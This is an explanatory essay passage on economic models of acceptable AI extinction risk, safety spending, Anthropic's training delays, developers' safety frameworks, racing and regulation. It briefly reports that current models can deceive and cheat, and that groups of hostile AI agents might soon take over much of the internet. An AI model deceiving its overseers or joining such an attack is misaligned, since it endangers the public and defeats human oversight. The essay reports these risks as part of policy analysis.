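While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Each year also carries a risk δ of human extinction, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which survivors consume c forever. The planner chooses T to maximise

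e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u is the utility of a year's consumption and death has a utility of zero.

Running the AI for one more year raises utility by about g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It also brings an expected loss of δ × u(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which gives the condition

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. This value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

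How quickly v rises depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, gamma. If c is measured relative to today's US average, v is 6 + ln c when gamma is 1 (logarithmic utility) and 7c − 1 when gamma is 2. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10.

| Gamma | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction | Years of use at 2% annual risk |
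|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. But if the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is below today's v, so the planner should stop at once for any gamma. The switch from continuing to stopping at once occurs at an annual risk of about 1.7%.

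Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", and the growth rate matters just as much. If the AI brought 5% growth instead of 10%, g/δ would be 5 even at a 1% annual risk, and the planner would again stop immediately. The table therefore illustrates how the answer depends on the inputs, but it does not establish how much risk is acceptable.

People who agree on every probability may also disagree about how much risk to accept. With gamma at 2, someone who consumes half the US average would accept an annual risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would refuse anything above about 0.8%. Jones's planner adds up their welfare and chooses for both, but a developer has no comparable mandate.

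### Why logarithmic utility is bold here

Under the Kelly rule, logarithmic utility rules out any chance of losing everything, because ruin has a utility of minus infinity. Jones's model also uses logarithmic utility, but it allows a one-in-three chance of extinction because it treats extinction as a finite loss of utility. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and the utility of an average American's life today at 6.

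In those units, another year of 10% growth adds 0.1 to utility, while a 1% risk of extinction reduces expected utility by 0.06. After 40 years of growth, utility has reached 10, so a 1% risk reduces expected utility by 0.1, and the planner stops. With a 2% risk, the expected loss is 0.12 from the start, more than the 0.1 gain.

With logarithmic utility, living on about $100 a year is as bad as death. With gamma at 2, life is worse than death below about $5,700 a year, which is even stranger because billions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living. The cautious results for gamma at 2 therefore describe rich people more convincingly than poor ones.

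Their caution comes from utility levelling off at high consumption. With gamma at 2, utility cannot exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would add only 1 to the present 6. A planner choosing between today's consumption forever and a gamble on infinite consumption would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. With logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

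### Longer lives

AI might also help people live longer. Jones's second model includes this possibility and treats extinction as a single risk when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With gamma at 2, total welfare is

7/r − 1/(r + g),

where r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. It includes the death rate and starts at 2%.

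- Without AI, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.
- With 10% growth, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 342.
- With 10% growth and half the death rate, r falls to 1.5% and welfare is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 ≈ 458.

The planner should adopt the AI if the chance of survival multiplied by welfare with AI exceeds 325. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%, if AI only raises growth, and 29% if people also live twice as long.

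| Gamma | 10% growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A cautious planner would accept much more risk for longer lives than for unlimited wealth. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both concern the chance of being alive. Extra consumption, by contrast, loses most of its value to people who already have plenty.

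To get the 29%, Jones assumes that the death rate would stay at 1% forever without the gamble. If slower medical research would halve that rate in 20 years anyway, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 12%, because the AI would only bring the improvement forward.

Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, a planner who hardly discounts the future should accept almost no risk of losing it. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's cases, largely because longer lives produce a much larger future population. Someone who does not think a larger population is better in itself has little reason to accept that result.

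Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. But extinction also ends every family, culture and institution, and many people would give up more to avoid it. Accounting for that preference would lower all the figures in the table.

### Spending to lower the risk

These calculations take the risk of extinction as given. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

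Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, allows for this by letting society pay to reduce the risk. Jones compares this spending with the response to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output when it faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual output per person of $85,000.

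If s is the share of national income that society spends on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01, a 1% risk as a reasonable benchmark, and a value of about 180 years of consumption for the rest of an average American's life. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.018, so society should spend roughly 1.8% of its income.

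A fuller version of the model gives larger figures. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, and in 65% of them the best level was at least 1% of GDP, or about $290 billion a year for the United States. Jones gives no weight to future generations in these results.

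In a third of the simulations, the best level of spending was zero. This happens when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. For example, if the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, even the first dollar would buy too little safety to be worth spending. The case for a large budget therefore depends on research or safeguards that work.

A developer will usually spend less on safety than society would want, because it pays the whole cost and receives only a small part of the benefit. Jones calls the effects of the laboratories' actions on others "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Some developers already bear substantial costs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

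### Waiting periods and delays

A developer can also accept delays to improve safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two measures that Amodei announced in November 2026. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. No incident prompted this delay, which was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment.

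Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. These decisions resemble a safety-first rule because the work stops until a condition is met, but Anthropic has not assigned a probability to the condition.

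In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time these measures gain. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. In the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues during the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

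| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every improved model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei proposes that the law require the longer wait. A short wait for every new model can gain more time than a single six-week delay, because it slows each step of a process in which models help build their successors. These estimates are all medians of very uncertain forecasts.

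Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and people who would die waiting for a cure have not agreed to a slowdown either. Adding a delay to Jones's second model roughly shows the trade-off. Suppose gamma is 2, a safe AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, and adopting it today carries a 10% chance of extinction. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers that chance by about half a percentage point.

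Counting lives gives a similar answer. Halving a 1% death rate among 8 billion people would postpone 40 million deaths a year, or 0.5% of the population, so delaying that benefit by a year would have to lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point to break even. On the same assumptions, a six-week delay that postponed the benefits by the full six weeks would have to lower it by about 0.05 percentage points. If the delay postponed the benefits by only 2 or 3 days, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

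Whether a delay lowers the risk depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks the calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that period were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these failures directly. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

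### Do safety frameworks set a numerical limit?

The largest developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Its numerical thresholds measure capabilities, such as a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report explaining whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. This resembles an expected-utility comparison, but without published probabilities or values. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades risks in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000. In Jones's model, with gamma at 2 and no gain in life expectancy, a planner should reject the first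 risk and accept the second.

OpenAI's framework also starts from what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches that level. The April 2025 version defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it set no maximum probability for such harm. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

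The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework used similar "critical capability levels". Once a model reached one, the company had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release, but the framework did not express acceptable risk as a probability.

| Developer | What triggers stronger measures | What the developer must decide | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities, or faster AI progress | Whether the benefits justify the risks | Expected utility without numbers |
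| OpenAI (2025) | A "High" or "Critical" capability | Whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Safety-first without a stated cap |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A critical capability level | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Safety-first without a stated cap |

Developers have good reason to avoid numerical risk limits, because nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. Aircraft regulators aim for fewer than about one catastrophic failure from a given cause per billion flight hours, but aircraft manufacturers can test parts and learn from decades of accidents. Still, even an approximate limit would let outsiders see and challenge how much risk a developer accepts.

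A threshold can also take effect too late. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined, based on what it expects from future models, that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. In an earlier version of the filing, the company admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's unredacted figures, calculated that progress by July was already 1.97 times the earlier pace. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

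As with caps on single tasks, a precise cap for each model would not limit the total risk. Suppose five developers each build three frontier models a year, and each model carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 14%.

Companies can share a risk budget among their own agents, but no developer can enforce one on its competitors.

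### Competition between developers

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026 and now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others.

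Suppose a careful developer's next model would carry a 2% chance of catastrophe, a competitor's would carry 5%, and only the first model finished matters. If the careful developer stops, the risk is 5%. If it continues, with an even chance of finishing first, the risk is 3.5%. Continuing therefore seems safer, even though 3.5% is a very high risk.

The argument fails if competition makes both developers careless. If racing doubled both risks, to 4% and 10%, the average would be 7%, and the world would be safer if the careful developer stopped. In this example, continuing is worthwhile only if racing raises both risks by less than about 43%. Each developer may also believe that it is the careful one. Both can then justify continuing by pointing to the other, without showing that the overall risk is acceptable.

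Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can also draw others into a "race to the top" on safety. He says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, the rivals soon become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them does not make up for the extra speed.

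Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, but its own safeguards fall short of theirs. A close race against less careful companies fits neither situation, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise is therefore weakest in the situation developers are usually in.

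One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* calls the move from an unconditional commitment to a conditional one a massive change. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It considers honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company will not keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

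The six-week delay is some evidence against the strongest form of the competition argument, since Anthropic accepted it without waiting for its rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI says it too paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. Neither case shows that a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its position.

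### Coordination, regulation and liability

If all developers wait equally long, none falls behind. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before continuing. Such an agreement needs verification, because a company that secretly continued would gain the lead. Amodei's plan therefore begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. He adds that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

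Chinese competition limits what coordination within the United States can achieve. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland agrees that the lead is short but argues that if making superintelligent AI safe requires many years, as the AI Futures Project believes, the United States should pause AI research soon and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations fail, the group favors resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

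Governments could also impose the delay. Amodei wants them to be able to block the training or release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. He is open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research but prefers pauses that end when safeguards are ready, because these reward companies for making safer models. The AI Futures Project prefers the computing limits. Pauses tied to safety give better incentives if regulators can judge which models are safe. Regulators can limit computing power without that judgement, which is a large advantage while the probabilities are unknown.

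Liability works best for losses that a developer can pay for. Amodei suggests that within 6 to 12 months a group of hostile agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay for $300 billion of damage, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a reason to prevent such an attack. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with AI regulations. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own.

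Liability gives developers no incentive to avoid causing extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. A developer can therefore use expected value for losses it could fully repay, as long as it counts the harm to everyone. A safety-first cap is more suitable for losses nobody could repay, and a public authority should set it for all developers together. The authority could use calculations like Jones's to choose the cap, but it would also have to answer to the people who bear the risk. Until such a cap exists, each developer chooses a level of risk for everyone else, even if it never states one.
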